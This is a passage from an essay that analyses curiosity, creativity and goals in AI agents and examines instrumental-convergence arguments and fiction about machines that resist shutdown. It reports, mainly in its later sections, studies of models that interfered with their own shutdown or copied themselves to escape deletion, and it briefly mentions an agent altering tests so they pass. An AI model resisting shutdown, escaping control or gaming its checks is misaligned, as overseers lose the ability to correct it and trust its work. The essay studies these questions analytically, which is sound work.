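| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights, but two agents managed only four cubes | Similar heights, all above four cubes |

Twelve cubes are enough for only two towers of five, so an agent can build more only by discovering that throwing the rock hard creates new cubes. The researchers deleted every mention of this from agent 2's notes and ran the edited and unedited versions five times on each task. With the edited notes, the agent's tower count fell from six to two, and its other scores stayed the same. This is strong evidence that the skill was stored in the written notes, although the researchers edited the notes of only three agents.

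Notes could also mislead the agents. Agent 7 had written that placing cubes was unreliable and that it should build towers by throwing them. When the researchers deleted this false note, it built taller towers. Agent 12 had recorded as verified that jumping was useless for climbing, and it never stood on a raised platform. Someone who watched it draw butterflies and sailboats for hours might conclude that it preferred drawing to climbing, when it may have believed that it couldn't climb.

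Six agents discovered that a cube flies much higher if the agent throws it while rising in a jump, which the researchers did not know. Agent 1 expected such a throw to reach a height of about 26, but the cube reached 32. The agent guessed that the cube had picked up some of the agent's upward speed, and reasoned that a throw on the way down should therefore go less high. That throw reached 16, compared with about 20 from a standing throw. The program does give a thrown object 35% of the thrower's velocity. An AI coding assistant added that rule when it wrote the island's code, though no person had asked for it.

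### How much came from the instructions

All thirteen agents began with a file that described them as naturally curious agents who got bored easily and loved exploring and learning new things. The system prompt instructed them to embody this persona, so an agent that explores may only be doing as it was told.

Cloos and colleagues therefore ran five more agents without the file and with a system prompt that gave little more than the locations of the folder and the island, and found no clear difference in the range of activities. Five agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and five using Kimi K2.6 had the full description of a curious character but did a much narrower range of things. Only one of the GPT-5.5 agents reported building a tower. The description was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the varied activity, though the GPT-5.5 and Kimi agents also ran in different coding assistants,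 which may account for some of the difference.

The agents without the description still had other guidance. Their note templates had places for techniques, hypotheses and what would confirm or refute each one, so an agent might run experiments partly to have something to enter. As far as the paper reports, the agents also kept receiving the instruction to do whatever they wanted. An agent trained to be helpful might take this as a request to look busy or to produce something interesting for whoever was watching. In early runs that were less well isolated, some agents inferred that they were the subjects of an experiment and wrote notes about its possible purpose.

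Experimenters could separate some of these motives by giving agents blank notes and a neutral automatic message, such as one that reports only the time. If the agents kept inventing games, the templates and the invitation would not be the reason. Post-training could still be the source, because developers have rewarded these models for taking initiative on long tasks.

### Five conditions for curiosity

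*Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) argues that an agent that explores is curious only if it explores for the right reason. One co-author is Schmidhuber, whose work on rewarding surprise and learning progress started much of this research. The paper argues that current language model agents "explore stochastically". The network is a fixed function from input to output, so trying many ideas or reading more text changes the input but not the function. In the paper's view, curiosity is a kind of computation, and behaviour does not amount to curiosity however varied it is. The paper sets out five conditions for curiosity and proposes behavioural tests for the first four.

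| Condition | What the agent must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the environment | Predict how its surroundings will respond to its actions | Record its predictions before it acts and score them |
| Update from interaction | Improve those predictions during the episode because of what it observes | Compare its errors on new cases with those of an agent that did not get the observations |
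| Act to learn | Choose actions because it expects to learn from them | Offer actions equally useful for the task; it should prefer the more informative one, but not once the signal that rewards learning is removed |
| Retain the improvement | Keep what it learned after the observations have left its input | Erase its input, with and without its stored memory |
| Choose what to investigate | Come up with the question itself | None |

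An agent that meets the first four is curious within a subject that someone has given it, and one that meets all five is curious in an open-ended way. Amayuelas and colleagues describe two agents studying a new material. The first thinks up many hypotheses and tests them in no particular order. Only the second is curious, because it works out what each hypothesis predicts, runs the experiment that would best tell the hypotheses apart, and uses the result to choose the next experiment. Voyager falls short because it has no component that scores predictions about the game, so its choice of task can't depend on where those predictions might improve.

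Amayuelas and colleagues do not discuss the island agents, but the published records allow a provisional answer for each condition.

The agents sometimes met the first condition. Agent 1 wrote down how high a throw would go before making it, and could compare the prediction with the result. Nobody has checked whether the agents made such predictions routinely or only when writing about an experiment.

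The agents probably met the second condition. Agent 1 changed its account of throwing because of what it saw, and its new account was right about the direction of the effect. Its numerical predictions did not clearly improve, since it later expected a throw from a high platform to reach about 54 and the throw reached 62. This condition concerns how well agents predict, but the later tasks measured how well they performed. Researchers could test prediction by asking experienced and new agents to predict the same hundred throws.

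The important open question is whether these agents meet the third condition. Agent 1 chose the throw on the way down because its result would support or undermine the guess, which is what a curious agent would do. But agent 12 can't have learned much about the island from its twenty-fifth drawing, and we would more naturally call a person laying out a sailboat playful than curious. No one has identified a signal inside these agents that represents expected learning, so no one can test whether removing it changes their choices.

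The evidence is strongest for the fourth. Knowledge survived the hourly resets, agents with blank notes lacked it, and deleting a passage from the notes removed one skill without affecting others. However, these results again show only that performance survived, not that predictions did. False beliefs survived just as well.

The agents seem to meet the fifth at least in part, since nobody asked them how a jump affects a throw, but people chose the island and its objects. Amayuelas and colleagues criticise AutoDiscovery for a similar limit, because the system picks its own research questions but only about data that people supply.

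### What each side can answer

Cloos and colleagues claim only that the behaviour has the signs of play, and leave open what mechanism produces it and whether the agents enjoy anything. They can point out that biologists recognise play in animals without knowing the computation behind it. They also argue that the agents were not just replaying memorised examples, since they learned facts about a world that did not exist when the network was trained. Amayuelas and colleagues allow the predictive component to consist of written hypotheses, so a network that never changes could still be part of a curious system if its notes serve as that component.

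The best counterargument is that a good imitation of a curious explorer would also discover things. A network trained on thousands of accounts of experiments can produce the next step of one, and carrying out that step, such as a throw on the simulated island, will give a real result. The discovery shows that the method worked, but not that the agent used it out of a wish to know. Amayuelas and colleagues also cite evidence that language model agents often come across useful information and then fail to act on it, which is odd for an agent that wants to find things out.

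The two positions are closer than they look. When the relevant computation is hidden inside a network, Amayuelas and colleagues say only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity, and they propose to look for it with behavioural tests. The notes make one such test easy. Before an agent has asked a question, researchers could write the answer into its file, for instance that a thrown cube keeps some of the thrower's speed. An agent that throws cubes to find this out should then lose interest in that experiment and turn to another. An agent that is playing the part of a scientist, or that just enjoys high throws, would have less reason to stop.

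### Three senses of "its own goal"

In the weakest sense, a goal is a machine's own if nobody assigned it. Agent 12's sailboat and the CoinRun agent's goal of running to the right both meet this standard. But an unassigned goal may be only a side effect of training. The CoinRun agent never chose its goal from among others and could not have given it up for a better one.

A goal is the machine's own in a stronger sense if the machine considered alternatives and could have selected another. The robot with the cube does this when it decides to practise on the middle of the table, and agent 12 did it when it looked through its list for a missing shape. The rescue robot also selects its goals, but from options that follow from its designers' rules. A goal can be more or less the machine's own in this sense, depending on how many alternatives the machine can consider and how much its experience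 affects the choice. Researchers can measure both by running many copies from the same starting point and by editing what each one remembers. The thirteen island agents began identically and developed different habits, so what each had done before probably influenced what it did next.

In the strongest sense, a machine sets its own goal only if the goal can't be traced to people at all. No machine described here comes close to that. The island agents' network learned from human writing, people rewarded it in post-training, and the games it invented were mostly basketball, bowling and juggling. *Software Agents with Concerns of their Own* (2015) aims to build agents that begin with no goals or desires, discover goals that their behaviour already seems to serve, and then act on them deliberately. But somebody still wrote the procedure for discovering and adopting goals. The same paper cites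 a principle from the theory of social action that an agent adopts a goal only if it believes the goal will serve other goals it already has. If that is right, no agent could choose its first goal this way.

If the strongest test required goals that owe nothing to anything outside the agent, people would fail it too, since their goals go back to evolution, parents and the company they keep. It is more useful to ask how much of a particular goal came from the agent's makers. The rescue robot's makers supplied all of its wish to warn the team except the occasion for it. Agent 1's makers supplied much less of its attempt to find out what happens to a cube thrown on the way down. That attempt concerned a rule of the island that no person had written or knew about.

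The tax agent's goal of producing a list with no failed tests is its own in the first sense, because the company never asked for it. The goal is the agent's own in the second sense only if the agent considered leaving the test alone and decided against it. But if the developers rewarded the agent for passing tests by any means, the goal can be traced to them, even though none of them wanted it.

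## Does creative work show a motive to create?

One of the island agents laid out a sailboat in cubes, although nobody had asked for one. A person who did this would probably have wanted to make it. Calling the agent's work creative doesn't show that the agent wanted to make it too, because people use the word for three different things. A product is creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. A process is creative if it can lead to such products other than by luck. The word can also refer to the maker's reason for creating, such as enjoying the work or needing the money.

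A creative product does not guarantee that anyone had a reason to create it. Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, point out that nature produces shells, leaves and landscapes that people find new, surprising and valuable, although no agent makes them.

### Boden's three kinds of creativity

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden defined creative ideas as new, surprising and valuable. She distinguished ideas new to humanity from those new only to the person or program that has them. She also described three kinds of creativity, which differ in what makes an idea surprising.

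Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way. An island agent did this when it arranged twelve cubes as a clock face and stood among them as the hour hand.

Exploratory creativity means finding new ideas within a "conceptual space", the range of possibilities that the rules of a style or subject allow. Colton (2008), in *Creativity Versus the Perception of Creativity in Computational Systems*, gives an example from HR, a program he built to invent mathematical concepts and make conjectures about them. HR produced the concept of a refactorable number, one whose number of divisors is itself a divisor. For example, 9 has three divisors (1, 3 and 9), and 3 divides 9. Starting from only multiplication, HR took ten minutes to find that odd refactorable numbers are perfect squares. This is true because an odd number has only odd divisors, so if the number of its divisors is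 one of them, it has an odd number of divisors. Divisors come in pairs that multiply to the number, so their count is odd only when one divisor pairs with itself, which makes the number a square.

Transformational creativity changes the rules so that people can have ideas that were previously inconceivable. Non-Euclidean geometry is a human example. Machine examples are harder to find, but Colton's painting program, The Painting Fool, is a candidate. It invented scenes such as city skylines by evolving them towards a standard that Colton had written. In a later version, another program, HR, generated the standard, so nobody had specified it, but HR could generate only standards that its own rules allowed. Whether The Painting Fool transformed its space of possible scenes or explored a larger one therefore depends on where we draw the boundary of that space.

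Boden's categories describe how an idea relates to earlier ideas. HR's conjecture is exploratory whether or not HR had any wish to find it.

### Judging the work alone

In 2007 Graeme Ritchie, who works on computer-generated humour and language, proposed assessing a program's creativity only by what it produces. Colton summarises his reasons as follows. We usually judge people by their work, so judging programs by theirs treats both alike. We often cannot observe the process. And if someone invents a new method of working, we can judge the method as another product.

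Ritchie's 18 criteria depend on ratings of a program's output and on an "inspiring set", the existing examples that influenced how the programmers built the program. Suppose a program produces 20 pictures and people rate 16 of them highly. Two of those 16 are copies from the inspiring set, and the other 18 pictures are new. The share of highly rated pictures is 16/20 = 0.8, the share of new ones is 18/20 = 0.9, and the share that are both is 14/20 = 0.7. If the pass mark is 0.5, the program passes all three of these criteria.

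In *A Reductio Ad Absurdum Experiment in Sufficiency for Evaluating (Computational) Creative Systems*, Ventura tested this approach with an imaginary program called RASTER, which fills a 450 by 350 pixel grid with black and white at random. It then picks a random picture from the web, converts it to black and white, and compares the two. If they are nearly the same, RASTER outputs its own image. Otherwise it starts again.

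Almost everything RASTER outputs is a recognisable picture, so its average rating and its share of good pictures are both high. It has no inspiring set, so all of its pictures count as new, even though each one closely matches an existing picture. Most of Ritchie's criteria do not apply to a program this simple, but RASTER meets the three that do.

RASTER could never work in practice, because there are about 10<sup>47,000</sup> ways to fill the grid, but it can still be a counterexample to a definition, like Block's lookup machine. Ventura thinks RASTER is definitely not creative and suggests adding a criterion for efficiency, such as the share of attempts that the program keeps. He also describes a faster version that starts by recombining existing images. This version passes six of the seven criteria that apply to it, and he is less sure whether it is creative.

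### Asking how the work was made

Colton argues that people also consider how an artist worked, and that they are right to do so. He imagines an art lover at an exhibition who sees two paintings of seemingly random dots. One artist explains that each dot stands for a friend, its colour shows how she feels about the friend, and its position shows how close they are. The other says he dabbed on random colours. The art lover decides to buy the first painting, but a week later he cannot tell which of the two it is, and he buys neither.

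The story is about motive as much as process. The first artist had a reason for each dot, but the canvas did not show it. The art lover knew of it only because she told him, and he would have believed her just as readily if she had made it up.

Colton proposes calling software creative if we perceive its behaviour as skilful, appreciative and imaginative. By appreciative he means that it has some ability to judge the value of its own work. AARON, a program that the artist Harold Cohen developed over decades, painted skilfully and invented its own scenes, but Colton does not call it creative because Cohen had to choose each morning which pictures to keep. He does consider the program HR creative, since it scores its concepts for interest and builds on the best ones.

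Ventura argues that RASTER meets this standard too, because its random search is imaginative, comparing its images with a real picture is a kind of appreciation, and it has the skill to output only recognisable images. Colton could answer that nobody who understood the program would perceive it that way, but then the verdict depends partly on how the program is presented, which Colton accepts. He wrote The Painting Fool's website in the program's own voice and posted videos of it adding each stroke. He had the impression that people valued the paintings more after watching, though neither the voice nor the videos gave the program a reason to paint.

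### Output that the designers cannot explain

In notes published in 1843, Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything" and could do only what people knew how to order it to do. *Creativity, the Turing Test, and the (Better) Lovelace Test* (Bringsjord, Bello and Ferrucci, 2001) turned her remark into a test. Roughly, a machine passes if its designer cannot explain how it produced its output. Vice adds that the designers must not have engineered the machine to produce that output and that the output must not be a hardware fluke.

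RASTER fails this test because its designer can explain completely how any picture came about, even without being able to predict the next one. HR fails for the same reason, although Colton believes that its conjecture about odd refactorable numbers was new to mathematics. A large language model seems to do better, because nobody can trace how its billions of numbers led to a particular poem. A strict judge could still fail it, since its developers built it to write text. Mind Matters' *Thinking Machines?* (2020), an article on whether any program has passed, warns that surprising results are not the same as creativity.

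The test helps to exclude the explanation that the designers thought of the idea themselves and stored it in the machine, as Block's programmers did with every reply. But a designer's ignorance is very weak evidence of a motive. HR might begin to pass the test, with its program unchanged, if Colton lost his notes and forgot how it worked, and a model would begin to fail if researchers traced every step behind its poem. Neither event could change whether the machine has a motive. Understanding a mechanism does not rule out a goal either, since anyone can see the two crossed wires that make Braitenberg's Vehicle 2b seek the lamp.

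### Why does the program create anything?

Guckelsberger, Salge and Colton (2017), in *Addressing the "Why?" in Computational Creativity*, imagine that The Painting Fool must answer questions truthfully. Asked why it painted a portrait in a certain way, it could reply that it had read a newspaper article, which set a simulated mood. It read the article because its programmer told it to. The programmer wanted an interesting story behind the work so that the software would appear more creative. The answers are circular, and all but the first are about what the programmer wanted.

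Giving the program more internal states only postpones the question of why it creates. Another project let software generate its own consistent colour preferences, which would help explain its choice of colours but not why it has those preferences. Robots with a curiosity reward have the same problem. In the Curious Whispers project, simple robots listened for tunes that were neither too familiar nor too strange, and composed their own when the others' tunes were not interesting enough. Guckelsberger and colleagues see no reason why such a robot should seek interesting tunes, because its existence does not depend on them.

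Their solution starts from living things. A cell continually rebuilds itself and dies if it stops, so some events are good or bad for the cell whatever an observer thinks of them. Following earlier work on artificial agents, they set two conditions for a system to have goals of its own. It must produce and maintain itself as a distinct thing that could cease to exist. It must also detect when it is nearing the limits of what it can survive, and move away from them.

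They argue that any system that meets both conditions has to be creative in a minimal sense. No fixed set of responses can cover every danger in a changing world, so the system must sometimes do something new to it that helps it continue to exist. They call this "adaptive creativity". The new behaviour must be valuable to the system, but it needn't match any human idea of beauty or use. The questions can then end with an answer about the system itself, that it would otherwise have ceased to exist. To build such agents, they suggest rewarding empowerment, since an agent with little control over what happens next cannot protect itself.

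Guckelsberger and colleagues say their two conditions may not be sufficient and that a large gap remains between these minimal agents and human artists. They also expect people to overlook creativity in systems whose bodies and needs are very different from ours.

Another problem is that this account makes creating an instrumental goal. The system does something new to survive, and would have no reason to if survival were easy. That doesn't fit a poet who skips meals to finish a poem. The account also has a practical drawback, because an engineer who followed it would give a machine a motive to survive, which is what researchers looked for in the shutdown experiments.

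### What current agents lack

Franceschelli and Musolesi judge agents built on language models by standards for both the product and its maker. They conclude that these agents already produce new, surprising and valuable results by combination and exploration. One of their examples is GPT-5.2, which derived a new formula in theoretical physics by simplifying a series of expressions, finding a pattern and proposing a general rule.

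They do not think current agents can achieve transformational creativity, because an agent chooses each step by predicting likely text and so stays within what its training data makes probable. Any new tools it writes for itself come from the same network, so they have the same limit. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a series of probable steps can lead to a result that no person has written down, and they accept that further training might push a model away from human patterns. They also admit that testing for transformational creativity may be impossible.

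On the side of the maker, they accept that agents have made some progress. An agent can evaluate a draft and try again, as people do, and it can respond to its surroundings and to other agents. They identify three gaps:

- Agents have no intrinsic motivation, because they work only on what someone gives them. A programmed curiosity reward is only an approximation to being interested in a task for its own sake.
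- Experience leaves no trace on the network. An agent can save notes or tools, but the same unchanged network reads them the next time.
- Agents have no intentions or personality. An agent may choose its next action, but it cannot decline to produce any output at all.

The island agents partly fill the first two gaps. Nobody assigned their games, and their notes changed what they did later, even though the network stayed the same. The third gap is illustrated by some agents that rested but still had to send a full stop. Franceschelli and Musolesi trace all three gaps to a lack of consciousness, which they think creativity requires. Someone who follows Chalmers in setting consciousness aside could still ask whether an agent has a stable goal of making things.

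They warn against filling the first gap completely. An agent that recast a dull problem as a more interesting one could greatly help researchers. But an agent with a real interest of its own might enjoy tasks that are useless or far from what people asked for, which could let it escape human control. They have a similar concern about an agent that learns from its own experience, sets its own goals and writes its own reward functions.

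### Comparing people and models

According to Franceschelli and Musolesi, studies have found that agents can match or exceed people at some tasks, including generating design ideas and solving scientific problems, particularly when they can look things up and get feedback. Researchers still disagree about whether this makes the agents creative. The results depend on the definition, the test, the task and how expert the human judges are. They also depend on the prompt, since models tend to produce generic work unless the request is specific and original. People who compare human and model work can therefore credit the model with some of its user's creativity.

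First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, controlled the questions more tightly by using problems that contributors had met in their own research and solved without publishing the answers. Expert referees graded the solutions without knowing who had written them, and considered novelty and exposition as well as correctness. In the second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on seven of the ten problems.

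These results are evidence of ability. In people, creative work is also some evidence of interest, because psychologists have found that people who enjoy a task tend to do it more creatively. Nobody has shown that the same holds for language models, so we cannot infer a model's interest from the quality of its work.

### Open problems in mathematics

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who keeps an online catalogue of them, chose 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and that he thought especially interesting and difficult. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, used them for the test that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) describe in *FrontierMath Erdős*. Each of five models had one attempt, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

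OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, and the other four models resolved none. In further attempts, some with larger budgets, Astra resolved three more. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the test's results page, lists 17 of the 68 as solved by the end of October, many of them in an OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

One of Astra's extra results concerns a question that Erdős first asked in 1931: how small can the largest of n whole numbers be if no two different selections from them have the same sum? The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 meet this condition, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2<sup>n</sup>. The best construction people had found brought this fraction down to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes if n is large enough, so the conjecture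 is false.

This is a strong example of a creative product by Boden's definition. It is new to humanity, it contradicts what Erdős expected, and Bloom had included only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The originality of the methods is less certain. Adamczewski and Bloom note that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a rearrangement of existing ones.

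We can infer little about motive from this result. Erdős asked the question, Bloom selected it, and Epoch AI told the model to resolve it. A model that wanted to know the answer would have worked on the problem, but so would one that only completes whatever task it receives. We can at least see this because we know who set the task. But as Epoch AI noted in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), AI companies had disclosed little about how they obtained their most impressive mathematical results, which makes it hard to tell how much people directed the work.

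### What choosing the question would add

Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their test measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them, which is often the harder part of research. The two abilities overlap somewhat, because a long proof requires finding intermediate questions. To disprove another of the conjectures, Astra removed a few connections at a time from a network of points until it was easy to colour, then worked out how to restore them while keeping control of the colours. Nobody gave it those steps, but they were instrumental goals that it needed to reach the goal it had been given.

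If an agent chose its own main question, observers could no longer explain its work by saying that someone had set the task. They could also look for a lasting interest in what it chose. But choosing a question does not by itself show a motive to create. HR chose on its own to investigate refactorable numbers, but it picked the concept with the highest score for interest, and its user had set the weights in that score. A language model that proposes a research question may similarly be repeating a kind of question that is common in its training data.

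A choice would be better evidence of a motive if it grew out of the agent's own work. *Specific curiosity as a cause and consequence of transformational creativity* (2015) describes a study of architects who kept noticing unexpected features in their own sketches and often redefined the design task as a result, which led to more discoveries. The paper proposes a program that likewise defines its task while solving it. To test whether such a program's interest depends on what it has found, experimenters could run copies from the same starting point, show each a different unexpected feature, and see whether their later questions diverge.

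Even an agent that chose its own question might want only the answer, or somebody's approval. To separate these motives from a motive to create, an experimenter could let an agent start work on a problem of its choice and then offer it a finished solution. An agent that wanted the answer should read the solution and move on. One that wanted approval should lose interest once it learns that nobody will see its work. An agent that wanted to create should look for a different solution or turn to another unsolved problem, even with no audience.

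A model could still do this by imitating the mathematicians described in its training data. Imitation would be a less convincing explanation if the agent kept returning to its own problem when instructed to do other work. Franceschelli and Musolesi warn that the same behaviour could take an agent out of human control.

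## What do fictional and popular accounts of machine motives leave out?

In many stories about machines that defy orders to stop, engineers build a very intelligent machine, which then turns out to want to survive, to rule or to be free. Critics usually complain that the story never explains where this desire came from. Intelligence helps a system reach the goals it has, but a chess program that learns to play better does not acquire new goals. Popular Science's *We're told to fear robots* attributes the idea of a robot uprising to a confused notion of intelligence that draws heavily on the will to power. *The selfish machine*, a forum post, adds that two equally intelligent systems could have entirely different aims, or none.

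### Stories with and without an explanation

In James Cameron's film *The Terminator* (1984), a soldier from the future explains that Skynet, a network of defence computers, became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them. He doesn't say why Skynet cared about threats to itself. The 1991 sequel adds that Skynet's operators panicked when it became self-aware and tried to switch it off, which explains when it attacked but not why it preferred to stay on.

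This complaint applies less to some older works. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", a factory makes artificial workers out of living matter. They damage themselves because nothing hurts them, so the factory's physiologist, Dr Gall, works on making them feel pain. Later, a visitor who pities the robots persuades him to make some of them more like people, which he does mainly by making them more irritable. Governments also arm robots and use them as soldiers. By the time the robots revolt, the audience knows who changed them and why. The changes explain the robots' anger better than they explain the ambition of Radius, a robot with an unusually large brain who says he wants to be the master of people.

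Arthur C. Clarke's novel *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) explains the computer HAL's behaviour more fully than the film of the same name. HAL exists to process information without distorting it, but the mission's planners order it to hide the real purpose of the voyage from the two astronauts who are awake. This conflict leads HAL to make mistakes, which lead people to consider disconnecting it. HAL has never slept, so it doesn't know that one can wake up again, and it mistakes disconnection for death. It also has orders to complete the mission alone in an emergency. This combination of a false belief and incompatible instructions is close to how some researchers explain the models that interfered with their own shutdown. Clarke later called HAL's breakdown a "Hofstadter-Moebius loop", and a 2026 paper on blackmail by language models has the term in its title.

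Isaac Asimov's robots want to survive because their manufacturer requires it. Under his Three Laws of Robotics, a robot must protect people, obey them unless this would harm someone, and protect itself unless this conflicts with the first two laws. In "Runaround" (1942), two engineers on Mercury casually order a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium from a pool. Speedy's makers had strengthened the third law because the robot was expensive. As Speedy nears the pool, the danger increases until it outweighs the order, so the robot circles at the distance where the two balance. An observer might think it was playing or broken, especially since it talks as if drunk. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, so that the first law overrides the other two.

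Asimov's "Little Lost Robot" (1947) gives a good reason for a robot's hiding but not for its supposed resentment of people. The makers have weakened the first law in a few robots, so that these no longer have to prevent harm to people. One of them hides among 62 robots that look the same because an irritated worker told it to go and lose itself. The robots' psychologist, Susan Calvin, also believes that this robot resents people, because all normal life resents domination, especially by inferiors. Critics object to this assumption, and Asimov gives no reason why it should hold for a robot designed to obey.

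Stanisław Lem rejected the assumption that great intelligence brings ambition in *Golem XIV* (1981). According to Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence in fiction*, its supercomputer stops helping people to win wars because it considers war illogical. Golem prefers to lecture on philosophy, and Lem's fictional instructions for its visitors warn that it has no personality that people would intuitively understand. But Lem also leaves a motive unexplained, since Golem wants to know things and nothing in the story shows why great intelligence should bring curiosity either.

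A story may need an opponent more than an explanation of where the opponent's goals came from. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Kanta Dihal, who studies stories about AI, describes Asimov's laws as a storytelling device and finds it slightly terrifying that a US Navy report referred to them.

### What the surveys counted

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Cave and Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and nonfictional works and identified four hopes, each with a matching fear. People hope for much longer lives but fear losing their identity. They hope for a life without work but fear becoming redundant. They hope that machines will gratify their desires but fear that people will no longer need one another. They hope for power over others but fear that the machines will rise up against them.

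In the last pair, the uprising is the reverse of people's wish for power. The survey covers what people want from machines and how they might lose control of them, so its categories don't show how many of the 300 works explain why a machine would rebel. *R.U.R.* and *The Terminator* both belong under uprising, but only *R.U.R.* explains why its robots are hostile. Counting the explanations would require asking a different question about each work, such as whether it identifies anything other than intelligence that gave the machine its goal.

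The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, held four workshops on stories about AI between May 2017 and May 2018. Its report traces such stories back to Homer's *Iliad* and criticises the common ones for focusing on machines with humanlike bodies and for depicting extremes of utopia or disaster. When a machine looks human, audiences can easily overlook the missing explanation of its motives because they assume it has ordinary human ones. Heider and Simmel's viewers attributed such motives even to cardboard triangles.

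### An argument that could fill the gap

An argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro would give Skynet a reason to stay on without giving it a survival instinct. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he considered a robot built only to play chess. He argued that, unless its designers took precautions, it would resist shutdown because it can't win games while it is off. For similar reasons, it would try to acquire resources and keep anyone from changing its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies drives, but they are mostly instrumental goals, since the robot has no reason to stay on except to win.

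The philosopher Nick Bostrom generalised this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He agreed with the critics that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. But he argued that agents with very different final goals would still tend to share some intermediate goals, including surviving, keeping their present goals, improving their own thinking and gathering resources. This claim is called instrumental convergence.

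*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), proved a formal version of part of the claim. In a small example of the reasoning, an agent can either let someone switch it off now or stay on and then choose between rooms A, B and C, where it will remain. Its reward depends only on which of the four outcomes it ends up in (off, A, B or C). The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to these outcomes in 24 different orders, and "off" gets the highest reward in 6 of them. In the other 18, or 75%, one of the rooms is best, so the agent should stay on. With 99 rooms, that share would be 99%.

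None of these reward functions includes a term for survival or power. Staying on is usually best because it can lead to more outcomes, and the one the agent prefers is likely to be among them. Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this result for environments with certain symmetries. If one choice keeps open a larger set of lasting outcomes, including a copy of everything the other choice offers, then most reward functions make the first choice optimal for an agent that cares enough about the distant future.

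### Objections and replies

The theorem counts reward functions, but designers don't choose them at random. Six of the 24 orders put shutdown first, and a designer who wants a robot that accepts shutdown needs only one of them. The theorem also describes the best possible policy for a reward, while Turner has argued that training on a reward need not produce a system that pursues it. The theorem makes it less surprising that a goal-directed system would avoid shutdown, but it doesn't give the probability that a particular trained system will.

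The computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a different objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (Scientific American, 2019). They argued that animals have a survival instinct because natural selection removed those without one. AI systems had no such history, so they could become intelligent without developing a wish to survive.

This is a good reply to a story in which a machine has an animal's instincts, but instrumental convergence doesn't require instincts. In a public exchange about the article, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot whose only reward is for fetching coffee. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone will switch it off on the way. If it can disable the switch first, doing so raises its chance of success from 99% to 100% and is therefore the best policy. LeCun answered that the robot would have no reason to stay on once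 it had delivered the coffee, and that only very careless designers would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards.

Google DeepMind's shutdown tests have since supported the first half of LeCun's answer, because none of the models resisted shutdown once their work was done. The second half assumes that designers can give the system the right objective, but goal misgeneralisation shows that rewarding the right thing doesn't guarantee this. Training is also a form of selection, although it selects for whatever earned reward, not directly for survival.

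In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to check which of the proposed means follow if an agent's basic desires are random. He found three biases. The first is towards choices that leave less to chance, because a gamble's value is an average over its possible outcomes and so is seldom the highest among the options. The second is towards preserving one's desires, as Bostrom had claimed, and the third is towards choices that leave more options open later. He found no bias towards the other means on Bostrom's list, and concluded that the three biases give at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

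The example with the rooms illustrates Gallow's third bias. If the agent instead chose once between being on and being off, with no further choices after either, random desires would favour each equally often. Survival is useful because it keeps options open, so the argument is weaker for a machine with one short task and few choices afterwards.

Philosophers disagree about the second bias. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take the means to it, because by then the agent no longer has the goal. This seems right about the moment of change, but it is less convincing about an agent that learns today that its developers will change its goal tomorrow. The agent still has the old goal today, and if that goal concerns what happens next week, allowing the change makes success less likely.

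Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the argument needs an account of what it is for an action to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means raising the probability of success, the account must also specify which alternative the action is compared with. Buying a second computer may make a chess program more likely to win than doing nothing would, but less likely than spending the same hour on practice. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne question how much the argument shows. A state may seek power without destroying every rival, because it also gives some weight to the people living elsewhere, and an AI system that wanted power might likewise not want it enough to wipe people out.

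In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry rejects the assumption that an AI system is an agent with a unified goal. He thinks models only appear to deceive, since there is no lasting agent whose survival is at stake. That is a reason to doubt that a chatbot has one ambition across all its conversations. But an instrumental goal doesn't need to outlast the task it serves, so an agent that has a goal for only one hour still has a reason to keep running for that hour.

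Instrumental convergence can supply the motive missing from a story only if the machine already has a goal that shutdown would keep it from achieving. The soldier in *The Terminator* could have said that Skynet's makers had told it to defend the country and that it reasoned it could not do so while off. That would have explained why Skynet resisted shutdown, but not why it decided to kill everyone, including the people on its own side.

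### Reports of a survival drive

News reports about real systems often have the same gap as the film. In a talk, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton described a test in which a chatbot copied itself to another server to escape deletion, and concluded, "They want to survive like we do." Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) reports that the researchers had instructed the chatbot to advance renewable energy at all costs and told it that nothing else mattered. They then gave it an email saying that the company no longer had that aim and was shutting the chatbot down. The email also explained how the chatbot could copy itself.

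Hinton's short version left out the assigned goal, the conflict and the hint. When Quanta Magazine asked whether he thought Claude had a survival instinct, he replied that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can create subgoals will realise that it needs to survive. This is the argument from instrumental convergence. It differs from wanting to survive "like we do", because people usually want to live even when they have no task to finish. Someone who heard only the short version would expect the chatbot to resist deletion whatever its instructions were.

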